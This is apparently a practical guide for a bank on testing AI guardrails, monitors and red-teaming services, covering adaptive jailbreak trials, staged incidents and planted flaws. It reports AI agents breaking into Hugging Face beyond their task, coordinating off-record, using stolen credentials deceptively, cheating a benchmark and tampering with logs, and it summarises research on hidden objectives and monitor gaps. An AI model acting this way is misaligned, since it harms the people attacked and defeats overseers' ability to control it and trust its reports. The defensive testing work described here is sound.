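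Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, produce much larger totals of hours. Anthropic ran one in 2025 for its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models, and the research paper's title refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". Anthropic lists a bounty among its protections against misuse, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a live bounty for prompt injection. A bounty total isn't comparable with AISI's hours, because many participants work in parallel and probably repeat each other's ideas. A vendor that runs a bounty should be able to say how long each participant tried and when the first one succeeded.

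Buyers also can't judge how long an attacker would need by looking at how much testing the developer did. For example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which may well have made the model safer but doesn't measure an attacker's time.

### Do real attackers work this hard?

Some researchers consider worst-case tests decisive. Nasr and colleagues follow a long tradition in computer security by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has ample computing power. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure. Apruzzese and colleagues, however, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that most real attackers use simple means. A buyer who accepts that argument might reasonably choose the product that stops the most common attacks, even if an expert could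 beat it.

Some of the evidence supports simple tests. AISI's experts broke one leading system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Timm and colleagues found that their expert-chosen combinations worked best against the same models and fields as the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93 for the two models that failed). The simple random search had already found the weak points, but it couldn't distinguish between the two models that survived. On Llama, a static test missed a large difference between two defences.

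Attackers also now need little computing power to keep trying. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker was a small, freely available model that took about four minutes per goal on a single consumer graphics card. Someone with little skill could run a similar program, so simple means may now include automated retries.

The disagreement matters most when the attacker stands to gain a lot. Seven hours of expert work at $100 an hour costs $700, well below the bank's estimated average loss of $5,000. Spending $700 would be a poor investment for someone who only wants the assistant to say something embarrassing.

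The bank can account for both simple and adaptive attackers. Suppose a product stops 85% of simple attackers and 30% of adaptive ones, and 5% of attackers adapt. It stops 82% of attackers overall. But if each adaptive attacker would steal 20 times as much as a simple one, the product prevents only 57% of the losses. As with the average loss, the bank can try several values for the share of attackers who adapt and for how much more they would steal.

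### If every filter falls

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If every product fails, a trial that records only success or failure can't rank them, so it should also measure how much effort each one takes to break. One of two systems AISI compared took about 40 times as long to break as the other. That extra time is worth paying for only if the bank can use it to notice the attack or make it unprofitable.

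Repeated probing gives the bank a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, the product flags every failure, and the bank suspends an account after five flags. The attacker then gets about five tries and a 5% chance of success per account, and would need 20 accounts to get back to 63%. The trial should record how many alerts come before each bypass. If two products are both bypassed on the 40th try, but one flagged 38 of the 39 failures and the other flagged only five because the model refused the rest, the first gives the bank far more warning. Staff should review an account before suspending it, because an honest customer may keep rephrasing a question that the filter wrongly blocks.

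Limiting an attacker's tries may help more than hiding information from it. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their test on 100 requests to Qwen without letting the attacker see any replies. The attacker succeeded on 70 when the model was undefended, compared with 72 when it could read replies. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41 instead of 48. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from reading replies, but vaguer refusals wouldn't have stopped most of these attacks.

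Detection works less well against the sender of an invoice, who can practise on a private copy of the product without alerting the bank. Here the bank has to rely more on other controls, such as a limit on payments to new accounts.

OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse, and makes its models more cautious with accounts it considers risky. Layers add less protection if they fail on the same attacks. On Qwen, the self-reminder failed on 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting, compared with 60% of all requests. In the static test, combining these two input defences cut attack success only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Adding the check on replies cut it to 9.7%, but the full combination also raised wrongful refusals on a set of harmless look-alikes from 9.6% to 19.6%.

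A layer can also weaken the ones behind it. An early version of the layered defence applied its protections only to messages that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier did not flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. After testing each product separately, the bank should give testers some time to attack the whole system it plans to run.

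### Handling and disclosing successful attacks

An adaptive trial produces working attacks, some of which may also work against other companies. The bank should run the trial on a separate copy of the assistant with dummy accounts and invented customers. Testers can usually replace the attacker's real goal with a harmless one, such as moving a test payment. The bank should encrypt the records, log who opens them and delete any harmful output it doesn't need as evidence. Managers choosing a product need the survival curves and a general description of the weaknesses, but not the text of the attacks.

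Researchers who publish such work often restrict the details. Timm and colleagues sent their full report to the affected companies before releasing a redacted version, and they offer the full report on request to governments, developers and established researchers. Bayoumi and colleagues share their attacks only on request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers both protecting attack details and giving auditors the access they need to check a result.

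The bank should report each bypass privately to the vendor, and to the model's developer if the model is also at fault. Finding the right contact may take effort, and AI Frontiers argues that AI developers need better channels for outside reports. The bank should normally wait to report bypasses until every product has finished the trial, so that no vendor can fix its product partway through. If the weakness affects a system that customers are already using, the bank should report it immediately and keep testing the frozen version.

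Testing a fix, like any retest, requires new attacks, so testers should spend a set amount of time looking for other ways to exploit the same weakness. After AISI broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates, but according to The Decoder, AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The bank should record how long each vendor takes to produce a fix and how long the fix works, because attackers will keep trying new attacks after the purchase.

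## How are monitors and red-teaming services tested?

Monitors and red-teaming services are harder to score than filters. A filter classifies each piece of text, so a buyer can count how often it is right. A monitor's alert has no effect until somebody reads it, and a red team delivers a list of weaknesses that nobody can check against a complete list, because none exists. To create known answers, the buyer can stage incidents for a monitor to detect and plant flaws for a red team to find.

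### Sessions and incidents

The bank should score a monitor on sessions and incidents rather than messages. A session is one customer's conversation, or one task an agent carries out from start to finish. An incident is a whole attack, however many sessions it takes. If an attacker sends 40 messages and the monitor flags only the tenth, it has still caught the incident. The bank can count false alarms by session, since a reviewer who gets three alerts about one conversation will normally read it once.

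Some incidents spread across many sessions. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. A monitor that looks at each session separately could raise 700 alerts about an attack like this, or none, and either way a reviewer might not realise that it was a single incident. A buyer that runs many agents should therefore stage a few incidents that can't be detected from any single session.

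The bank has to stage incidents because real ones are rare. It might have two in three months, and it would know only about the ones that somebody noticed.

### Staged incidents in shadow mode

A staged incident is a harmless imitation of an attack, run on the working system with dummy accounts and invented data. A small planning group could use the bank's threat model to write 40 incidents, such as an invoice that redirects a test payment. For each one, the group records when the first hostile act occurs, when the harm would occur and which logs should show it. It then spreads the incidents at random over four weeks, including nights and weekends, when fewer reviewers are at work.

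The group tells reviewers that the trial will include staged incidents, but not how many or when. One group member has to be reachable at all times, in case a reviewer is about to call the police or freeze a real customer's account. The staged incidents also need to be rare. If they caused half of all alerts, reviewers would expect an attack every time they opened an alert, and would probably do better than on an ordinary day.

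The monitors run in shadow mode, where they receive a copy of the activity and can raise alerts but not block anything. This lets the bank run two monitors on the same traffic without disturbing customers. The bank should exempt the dummy accounts from its existing controls, which might otherwise stop a staged attack halfway, leaving both monitors untested on the rest.

Each monitor needs its own reviewers, because someone who has identified an incident through Monitor A will recognise it at once when Monitor B flags it. The reviewers should swap monitors after two weeks, so that one unusually good reviewer doesn't decide the result. They should also be the people who will review alerts after the purchase, because if the vendor's analysts do it during the trial, the result mostly measures those analysts' skill.

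Suppose the bank's assistant handles 2,000 sessions a day, or 56,000 over the trial. Monitor A raises 120 alerts a day and Monitor B raises 30. Each monitor has one reviewer on duty, who spends six hours a day on alerts. At five minutes per alert, the reviewer can read 72 a day.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staged incidents that raised an alert | 34 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Reviewer opened the alert | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
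| Reviewer recognised the attack | 18 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Recognised before the harm | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Alerts per reviewer per day | 120 | 30 |
| Alerts left unread per day | 48 | 0 |

The bank would have recognised more attacks with Monitor B, even though Monitor A's vendor could truthfully advertise a higher catch rate (85% against 70%), because A's reviewer never opened 14 of the 34 alerts about staged attacks. A higher threshold might help Monitor A by leaving its reviewer with fewer alerts. If the bank saved the scores, it can work out which incidents would still have raised an alert, but it would need new staged incidents to find out how a less busy reviewer would handle them.

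With only 40 incidents, the comparison is also uncertain. If reviewers recognised 12 attacks with both monitors, 6 only with A and 13 only with B, the paired test described earlier gives a p-value of about 0.1. At that rate of disagreement, the bank would need about 114 staged incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. It can be more confident about the alert load, which it measured on 56,000 sessions.

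The bank should measure both the time from the first hostile act to the alert, which depends on the product, and the time until a reviewer recognises the attack, which also depends on the review queue. An alert that appears after four minutes is of little use if the money is gone after 30 minutes and the reviewer opens the alert after 50. The bank should treat incidents that nobody recognised as censored observations, as in the trial with adaptive attackers. Monitor A's reviewers recognised fewer than half of the incidents, so A has no median time to recognition.

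Before the trial ends, the bank should also stage a failure of the monitoring itself. It could disconnect one log feed and record how long it takes anyone to notice.

### Misses that nobody planted

Staged incidents only cover attacks that the planning group imagined. Auditors should look for others by reading a random sample of the sessions that neither monitor flagged. This also guards against the verification bias described earlier.

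In the example, that leaves about 52,000 sessions. If auditors read 600 of them, which takes about 50 hours, and find no attacks, then by the rule of three up to 0.5% of the sessions, or about 260, could still contain one. A clean audit of this size therefore rules out only a monitor that misses many attacks. The bank can learn more from the same hours by focusing on sessions where an attack would be expensive. If the assistant changed a customer's payment details in 400 of the unflagged sessions, auditors could read all 400, which would eliminate sampling error for that group.

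Auditors also miss attacks. The bank can estimate how many by slipping some staged incidents that neither monitor flagged into the auditors' sample. If the auditors spot only half of them, they have probably missed about half of the real attacks in the sample too.

The bank can also find misses by working back from stolen payments. Customers will report these to the fraud team whether or not the monitor flagged them, and the team can trace each one to its session. This may take months, so the bank should keep the monitors' trial records long enough to check them.

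### What a summary can leave out

A short report from a monitoring trial can omit the facts that matter most, as Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that examines activity afterwards from controls that block an action before it happens. As of August 2026, roughly half of the text its agents processed went through the main monitor. A second stage removed false positives and passed about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring didn't cover all use of its agents and that there were simple ways to switch it off, but described the specific weaknesses only in an unpublished version of the report.

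Coverage matters as much as the catch rate. If a monitor catches 90% of the attacks in the sessions it covers but covers only half of the bank's sessions, it catches about 45% of all attacks, assuming attackers choose their routes at random. An attacker who knew where the gaps were could avoid the monitor entirely. The bank should therefore stage incidents wherever its agents work, including in systems the vendor hasn't connected yet.

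For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the unpublished version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based their review solely on the report, so they too relied on Anthropic's account.

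Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, because describing how to disable a monitor helps anyone who wants to disable it. Publishing a vendor's records will often carry the same risk, but the vendor can still show them to a buyer in confidence. A buyer who sees only the public summary should assume that the monitor performs somewhat worse than the summary suggests.

It also helps if a report says how much evidence is missing, so that readers can tell how complete it is. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents inside four AI companies, states that, apart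 from listed exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The full record of the bank's trial includes every staged incident, even those the monitor missed, with the original logs, alerts, times and reviewers' notes. The original logs matter because many monitors use AI models to summarise long sessions, and a summary can mislead. METR had to use AI models to read most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project, under an innocent-sounding description. The AI-written account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A reviewer who relied on that account could easily have closed the alert. The bank should have someone compare a sample of the monitor's summaries with the original sessions, especially for staged incidents that reviewers opened but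 didn't recognise.

### Planting flaws for a red team

The number of weaknesses a red-teaming service reports doesn't show how good the service is. A report of only two could mean that the system is safe or that the team missed serious problems, and a long list may consist of duplicates and trivial complaints. The bank can test the team by giving it a copy of the assistant that contains weaknesses the bank already knows about.

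The best flaws to plant are real ones that the bank has since fixed, because they are realistically subtle. The bank might restore an old setting that let the assistant read too many customers' records, or remove the check on one type of attachment. It shouldn't test a supplier with a flaw that the same supplier found earlier. The planted flaws should cover each part of the system the team will examine, and someone at the bank has to confirm that every flaw can be exploited. The bank must keep clues to the flaws out of names and change logs, and the staff who answer the team's questions shouldn't know what the flaws are. The bank can tell the team that the copy may contain planted flaws without saying how many.

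Two services, with the same access and the same number of days, might produce these results:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Findings reported | 9 | 31 |
| Planted flaws found | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Genuine flaws that nobody planted | 2 | 3 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 8 |
| False or impossible to reproduce | 0 | 14 |

Service 2's report is more than three times as long, but 22 of its 31 findings are useless to the bank. Someone who doesn't know which service wrote a finding should try to reproduce it from the written report alone. The bank should decide in advance what counts as reproducing a finding, such as success in at least three of five runs. A genuine flaw that nobody planted counts in the service's favour, so the bank shouldn't record a finding as false just because it isn't on the list of planted flaws.

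Finding seven of ten planted flaws gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Ten flaws are therefore too few to rank two decent teams, but they are enough to identify a very weak one, since a team that found only two would have an upper limit of 56%. The bank would have to plant 40 flaws to narrow the interval for a 70% success rate to about 55% to 82%, and few companies could plant that many without making some of them artificial. The bank may learn more from the types of flaw a team missed. For example, a team that found every jailbreak but none of the flaws in the payment tool would be the wrong choice for the bank, regardless of its total.

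Buyers can also use the score to estimate the total number of genuine flaws. Service 1 found 70% of the planted flaws and two genuine ones, which suggests that there were about three genuine flaws in total (2 ÷ 0.7). The ends of the score's confidence interval give estimates of two and six, but this range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding exactly two. If the genuine flaws are harder to find than the planted ones, the estimate will be too low.

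### Estimating how many flaws remain

The bank can also estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered without planting any, by hiring two teams and comparing the flaws each finds. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds ten, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the system, its ten imply a total of 20:

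total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The two teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain, for a total of about 20. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples lowers the total to about 19, with a 95% interval that reaches about 25. The estimate also depends heavily on how the bank matches findings. If the bank decided that the teams had only four flaws in common, the estimated total would rise to 30, and with eight in common it would be 15. Whoever matches the findings should follow a written rule and do the matching before anyone calculates a total.

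The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. In practice, some flaws are easier for every team to find. For example, a system might have 20 flaws, ten obvious and ten obscure, with each team having a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Each team would find ten on average, with about eight in common, and the formula would give a total of about 12. The overlap is large mostly because both teams find the same obvious flaws, but under the formula a large overlap implies that few flaws are left.

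The problem is worse when both teams use similar methods. If they rely on the same attack software, and the assistant has another 20 flaws that the software can't find, their lists could look the same as in the first example. The bank would still estimate 20 flaws when there were 40, so it should treat the estimate as a minimum when the teams work in similar ways. Hiring teams with different methods reduces the problem, but both need to examine the whole system. If one tests only jailbreaks and the other only payments, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be much too high.

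The bank can use the planted flaws to check the method. If Services 1 and 2 found five of the same planted flaws, the formula gives 7 × 6 ÷ 5, or 8.4, when the true number is ten. This underestimate suggests that the estimate for the unknown flaws is probably too low as well.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-flaw trial on a language model itself. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give answers it predicted a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) would rate highly, even when those answers were worse for the user. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams, which had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, identified it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its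 replies, did not.

Access probably explains much of the difference, but only one team had restricted access, so the study can't separate the effect of access from that team's skill. The test also used only one planted flaw, so it shows little about how these teams would do on other flaws. A buyer should give a red team the same access in the trial as it will have in the paid work.

A follow-up from Anthropic, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), replaced the investigators with an AI agent. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%. A buyer comparing automated red-teaming tools should therefore set the same number of runs or the same total cost for each tool, because a vendor that quietly runs its tool many times will look better than one that runs it once.

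### Keeping the answers out of reach

An automated tester may also look for the answers instead of the flaws. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat for the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get it past the scoring software and also tried to tamper with the logs. The agents worked in separate sandboxes meant to contain them, but they could still share what they learned.

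The bank's list of planted flaws is an answer key of the same kind. An automated red-teaming tool that can read the list could report all ten flaws without testing anything. The list has to be on a machine that the tool can't reach and has no password for, because telling the tool not to look is not enough. The OpenAI case suggests that the scoring program and the original logs need the same protection, since a tool that can change either one could score well without the answers. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the system, with no shared storage where the tool could leave notes for its next run.

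To check whether these barriers have failed, the bank could leave a decoy list describing a nonexistent flaw in the test system. If the tool reports that flaw, it has read the list, and the bank should discard the score.

The bank should also check again that each planted flaw can be found by legitimate means. METR estimated that 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so agents could not pass those tasks honestly. A flaw that can't be found legitimately would unfairly lower a human team's score, and it may also make an automated tool more likely to cheat.

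## Should a buyer run the test alone?

A large bank can probably find the staff and money to write 400 attacks, label thousands of messages and pay testers to break each product. Most companies can't, and if twenty banks each run their own test, the industry pays twenty times for much the same work. A buyer can instead rely on a laboratory's published results or share one test with other buyers.

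| | Private test | Laboratory's published test | Test shared by several buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each buyer | Highest | Nothing, or the price of a report | A share of the common work, plus time spent agreeing on it |
| Relevance | The buyer's own traffic, threats and settings | General cases, often with default settings | Good for common threats if the buyers are similar |
| Secrecy | The buyer decides who sees the cases | The laboratory holds the cases | More people hold the cases, and one leak affects every member |
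| Independence | No vendor money, but staff may favour the current supplier | Depends on who pays the laboratory and whether vendors can withdraw | No vendor money, but members may have suppliers to defend |

Even a buyer who borrows everything else will have to measure false alarms on its own messages, because nobody else can.

### Why so few buyers test

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how poor products, which he called "lemons", can take over a market when buyers can't judge quality. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) applies his argument to security products.

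Suppose half the filters on the market are good and half are poor. A good one is worth $120,000 a year to a buyer and costs its vendor $90,000 to provide. A poor one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $80,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a good filter, so the vendors of good filters leave the market or lower their quality. Once only poor filters remain, buyers will pay at most $40,000. Many buyers would have paid $100,000 for a filter they knew was good, but vendors couldn't prove that theirs was.

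The buyer of a bad filter may never find out it is bad, because missed attacks often go unnoticed. Bad experiences therefore do less to correct this market than the car market, where buyers usually discover a bad purchase within months.

The Debate Security study draws on more than 100 confidential, one-on-one interviews that Joseph Hubback, a consultant, conducted in 2020. About half the interviewees were chief information security officers, and the others included vendors, company leaders, testing organisations and regulators. Hubback chose them for their expertise and to balance the different roles, so they weren't a random sample. Most worked in the UK or the US, and financial services was the best-represented industry. Ninety per cent of the interviewees said security technology wasn't as effective as it should be. Garrison Technology, a security vendor that sells to governments and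 companies, paid for Hubback's time, but he kept editorial control. Garrison might benefit if companies tested products as thoroughly as governments do.

One chief technology officer interviewed estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a security tool works, 19% look into it and 1% run a full set of tests. Other interviewees broadly agreed, but nobody had measured it. More than half of the security officers said, without prompting, that they rely on advice from peers. If the estimate is roughly right, most of those peers haven't tested the product either. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is failing due to ineffective technology*, few buyers outside government used detailed independent assessments, and even the largest organisations said they couldn't do all the assessments themselves.

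Cost is a large part of the reason. A telecoms security officer told Hubback that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the study's example, an attacker might spend $500,000 looking for a flaw in one product and then use it against every customer, while each customer has perhaps $10,000 to test that product. Fifty customers who pooled their budgets could match the attacker. Hubback asked participants how to fix the market before suggesting any answers. They mentioned joint testing and information sharing among customers 55 times, and better buying by individual customers 11 times.

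Shread (2022), in *Most Security Product Buyers Aren’t Getting Promised Results*, reports that a speaker on a panel with Hubback objected to the word "lemons" because vendors don't set out to make them. In his view, marketing departments make dramatic claims that no single tool could live up to in a complicated system. That is a fair defence of the vendors, but Akerlof's argument doesn't depend on dishonesty. Another speaker warned that a product may work in one environment but not in another, which matters more for buyers who hope to rely on someone else's test.

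Buyers still seem to have the same difficulty. In *Only 5% of organizations have full trust in their cybersecurity vendors* (2026), published by the security vendor Sophos, 79% of respondents said they struggled to assess whether new vendors were trustworthy.

### How a laboratory tests guardrails

AMTSO, the association behind the guidelines on agent security products, also has a standard for how laboratories should run public tests. A laboratory that follows it promises to announce the test publicly, treat all products fairly and equally, and disclose its funding, any conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the test's design. The laboratory may charge vendors for taking part, but can't charge them extra for being tested under the standard.

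SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing products that protect AI systems, and was written to comply with that standard. SecureIQLab considered products from 18 vendors, including Check Point's Lakera, Google's Model Armor and Cloudflare's Firewall for AI. The plan has 32 scenarios: eight on what users send, 13 on what the model produces, three on the documents it retrieves and eight on false alarms.

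SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and no custom tuning. Each product gets an isolated environment, which prevents one vendor's test from affecting another's. Scripts and human testers then attack it, running every case several times. Vendors receive their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them with evidence, but SecureIQLab makes the final decision. It may retest a product if it confirms a configuration error, and it applies any change in scoring to all vendors.

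The plan is sensible for a general test, but some of its features would make it less useful to the bank. It excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents, and only one scenario directly concerns an assistant that misuses its tools. The bank would therefore learn little about redirected payments from a good score.

The false-alarm scenarios all use harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as training material about prompt injection or a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card number. They can show which products wrongly flag such requests, but not how many of the bank's ordinary messages a product would block.

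The scoring also merges outcomes that AMTSO's guidelines for agent products keep separate. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it only logs, and 0% if it does neither. A product that blocks and logs three-quarters of attacks but misses the rest would score 75%, the same as one that blocks every attack but logs none, so the bank couldn't tell from the score which of the two it was buying.

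AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the public listing for the test, gives a publication date of 20 July 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Who can withdraw, and who pays

SecureIQLab lets a vendor opt out for only three reasons: its product is outside the scope of the test, it isn't generally available, or publishing the results wouldn't serve the public interest. But vendors can opt out until the dispute phase ends, by which time they have seen their results. The laboratory decides what counts as the public interest, so buyers have to trust it not to interpret the term too broadly. It does list any product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published". NIST's face recognition programme was stricter and stopped allowing withdrawals before testing began.

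SecureIQLab says it funds the test itself and that taking part doesn't influence scores. It also sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors with good scores are the most likely to buy that right, so selling it gives a laboratory some incentive to award many good scores. It is reassuring, though, that in March 2026 SecureIQLab reported a 62-point gap between the best and worst of 12 cloud firewalls, a different kind of product.

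Some tests depend on vendors agreeing to take part. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which imitate the methods of known hacking groups. In the late-2019 round that Debate Security describes, MITRE tested products from 21 vendors against a publicly known attack, so the vendors could prepare. It published what each product detected but no scores or ranking. Debate Security attributes the scheme's success partly to vendors' cooperation.

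Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the main round of MITRE's 2025 evaluation, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers. MITRE went ahead without them, so buyers couldn't compare these three major suppliers with the rest. Their absence doesn't show that their products would have done badly, because preparing for such a test takes engineers' time. A buyer running its own test has more leverage than MITRE, because it can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't take part.

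A rating can go out of date quickly, and the laboratory that issued it may close, as the history of NSS Labs shows. NSS Labs opened in 2007 and became well known for its firewall tests, selling the reports to buyers. A private equity company took it over in 2019, and it closed in 2020. A new version launched in 2025.

Palo Alto Networks (2018) advertised a "Recommended" rating from the original NSS Labs for an intrusion-prevention product that had stopped all 147 evasion techniques in the test. In November 2025 the new NSS Labs gave one of the company's firewalls 0% for resisting evasion of its exploit protection, and rated it "Caution". The products and tests were different, but NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* describes a cycle in which vendors build good defences against evasion, then later engineers neglect them or break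 them by adding features.

Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, which had also received a "Caution", fixed their products and asked for a retest. Twenty days after the first results, both had a "Recommended" rating. NSS Labs argues that this quick response deserves as much attention as the scores. A buyer should value a vendor that fixes flaws within weeks. But the retests confirmed that the two companies had fixed the evasions NSS Labs had found, and they are weaker evidence that the products would stop evasions it hadn't tried.

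NSS Labs published a method for testing AI guardrails in April 2026. In the announcement, which appears on the page *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), NSS Labs promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations and says vendors won't see all the test cases in advance. The method covers agents and their tools, so it is more relevant to the bank than SecureIQLab's plan. The number of variations is less impressive if many of them come from the same templates. NSS Labs doesn't seem to have published any guardrail results yet either.

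NSS Labs also makes money from vendors by selling them a testing service. It developed its guidance for buyers of AI security products with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. F5's *Setting the standard* calls the guidance "Not a vendor pitch" but a framework by people who work on these problems daily. Vendors know a lot about how their products fail, so they can improve the guidance, but they are unlikely to suggest questions that would expose weaknesses in their own products. A buyer can use the guidance as a checklist and add its own questions.

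Other comparisons come directly from companies with something to sell. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published on Red Hat's website, compares Red Hat's guardrails with a competing approach. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, follows its assessment of guardrails with a list of the company's products. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 AI agents by security risk. Adversa AI calls the ranking independent, although it sells AI security. Its conflict of interest is less direct because it rates other companies' agents, but it may gain customers if those agents look risky. The company points out that its method is open source and that people from OWASP, NIST and other bodies contributed.

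A tester with a stake in the result can still produce useful evidence, as Ivo AI did with its study of detectors on legal contracts. Publishing the method is a good safeguard against bias if outsiders can also get the cases and settings and rerun the comparison.

### Sharing a test with other buyers

Suppose a full private test costs a bank $200,000. About $150,000 of that goes on work that any similar bank would also need, such as writing attacks, building the test system and paying testers. The other $50,000 goes on collecting and checking the bank's own traffic. If five banks share the common work, each pays $80,000, plus the time its staff spend in meetings.

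The money saved by sharing a test matters most when a filter has little harm left to prevent. At 10,000 messages a day, the filter in the earlier cost example would save the bank about $1.6 million a year, and a private test would cost less than two months' savings. If the model resisted 90% of attacks by itself, the filter would save only about $29,000 a year. A private test would then cost nearly seven years' savings, and even a shared test would cost almost three.

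Sharing also produces more precise results. If a bank tests a tool on 80 attacks and measures a catch rate of 80%, the confidence interval is about 70% to 87%. If five such banks pool their attacks, they have 400, which narrows the interval to about 76% to 84%. The pooled result describes the five banks' combined threats, so each bank should also look at the results for the attacks most like those it faces.

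The banks can share attacks but will probably have different limits on false alarms, and the same threshold will flag different shares of their traffic. If the products return scores, the group can solve this in three steps:

1. The group runs every attack through each product once and saves the scores.
2. Each bank runs its own harmless messages through the same configuration and finds the threshold that meets its limit.
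3. Each bank looks up the share of attacks that scored above that threshold.

One bank might need a threshold of 0.91, at which the product catches 74% of the attacks, while another might be able to use 0.83, at which it catches 81%. The two banks might reasonably choose different products based on the same test. Each bank should check its false-alarm rate on messages it didn't use to set the threshold.

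One organisation, such as a laboratory or an industry association, should keep the shared set of attacks, because a leak would spoil it for every bank. Each bank would know only the attacks it contributed. The keeper should record which bank supplied each attack, so that the group can check whether one bank's incidents favour the filter it already uses.

Debate Security compares four ways to pay for independent assessment. If vendors pay, the market pays only once and customers share the cost through the price, but assessors may become less strict to attract business. If each buyer pays separately, assessors lose that incentive, but the market pays repeatedly for the same work. An association avoids both problems, though its members may argue over how to divide the bill. Splitting the cost between vendors and buyers balances the assessor's interests, but the market still pays more than once.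 Most of Hubback's interviewees preferred vendors to pay. For a small group of similar buyers, an association seems better, because vendors don't pay the assessor and dividing a bill five ways isn't very hard.

Cooperation has precedents. The mobile industry's association, GSMA, runs a scheme for assessing network equipment, and banks have shared information about threats through a common centre for more than 20 years. Debate Security cites a 2020 survey of financial firms in which 40% of respondents said they would be willing to investigate vendors jointly. The banks would need to check that each vendor's terms allow them to share results.

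### Borrowing a test and adding a local check

Public comparisons are most useful for shortening the list of candidates. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products and shows which are open source. It marks laboratory results as "pending", so it can help a buyer find products but not rank them.

GuardBench, which Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez released in 2024, goes further by gathering existing safety datasets and providing software to run guardrail models on them. A buyer can use it to drop a model that does badly on the kinds of harmful content the buyer cares about, or to see whether a free model comes close to a paid one. Its scores aren't enough to make the final choice, because Liu found that a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. A buyer should therefore reject only clear failures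 at this stage and keep any product with a mediocre score.

A small company can rely on someone else's test results if a missed attack would do limited damage and the test covered the version, settings and kinds of attack that matter to the company. Testing with default settings is less of a drawback for a small company, which will often leave them unchanged. A vendor that took part in SecureIQLab's test will have a detailed scorecard, which a buyer can ask to see even if the laboratory never publishes the result.

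For example, an online shop might have an assistant that answers questions about orders but can't issue refunds. The assistant receives 300 messages a day, and the shop can accept three false alarms a day, or 1%. The shop picks two products from public comparisons and runs a week of its own messages, about 2,100, through each. If a product raises 13 or fewer false alarms, the shop has good evidence that the product's false alarm rate is below 1%. A product with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about four times in five. Staff need to read only the flagged messages, which might take an hour.

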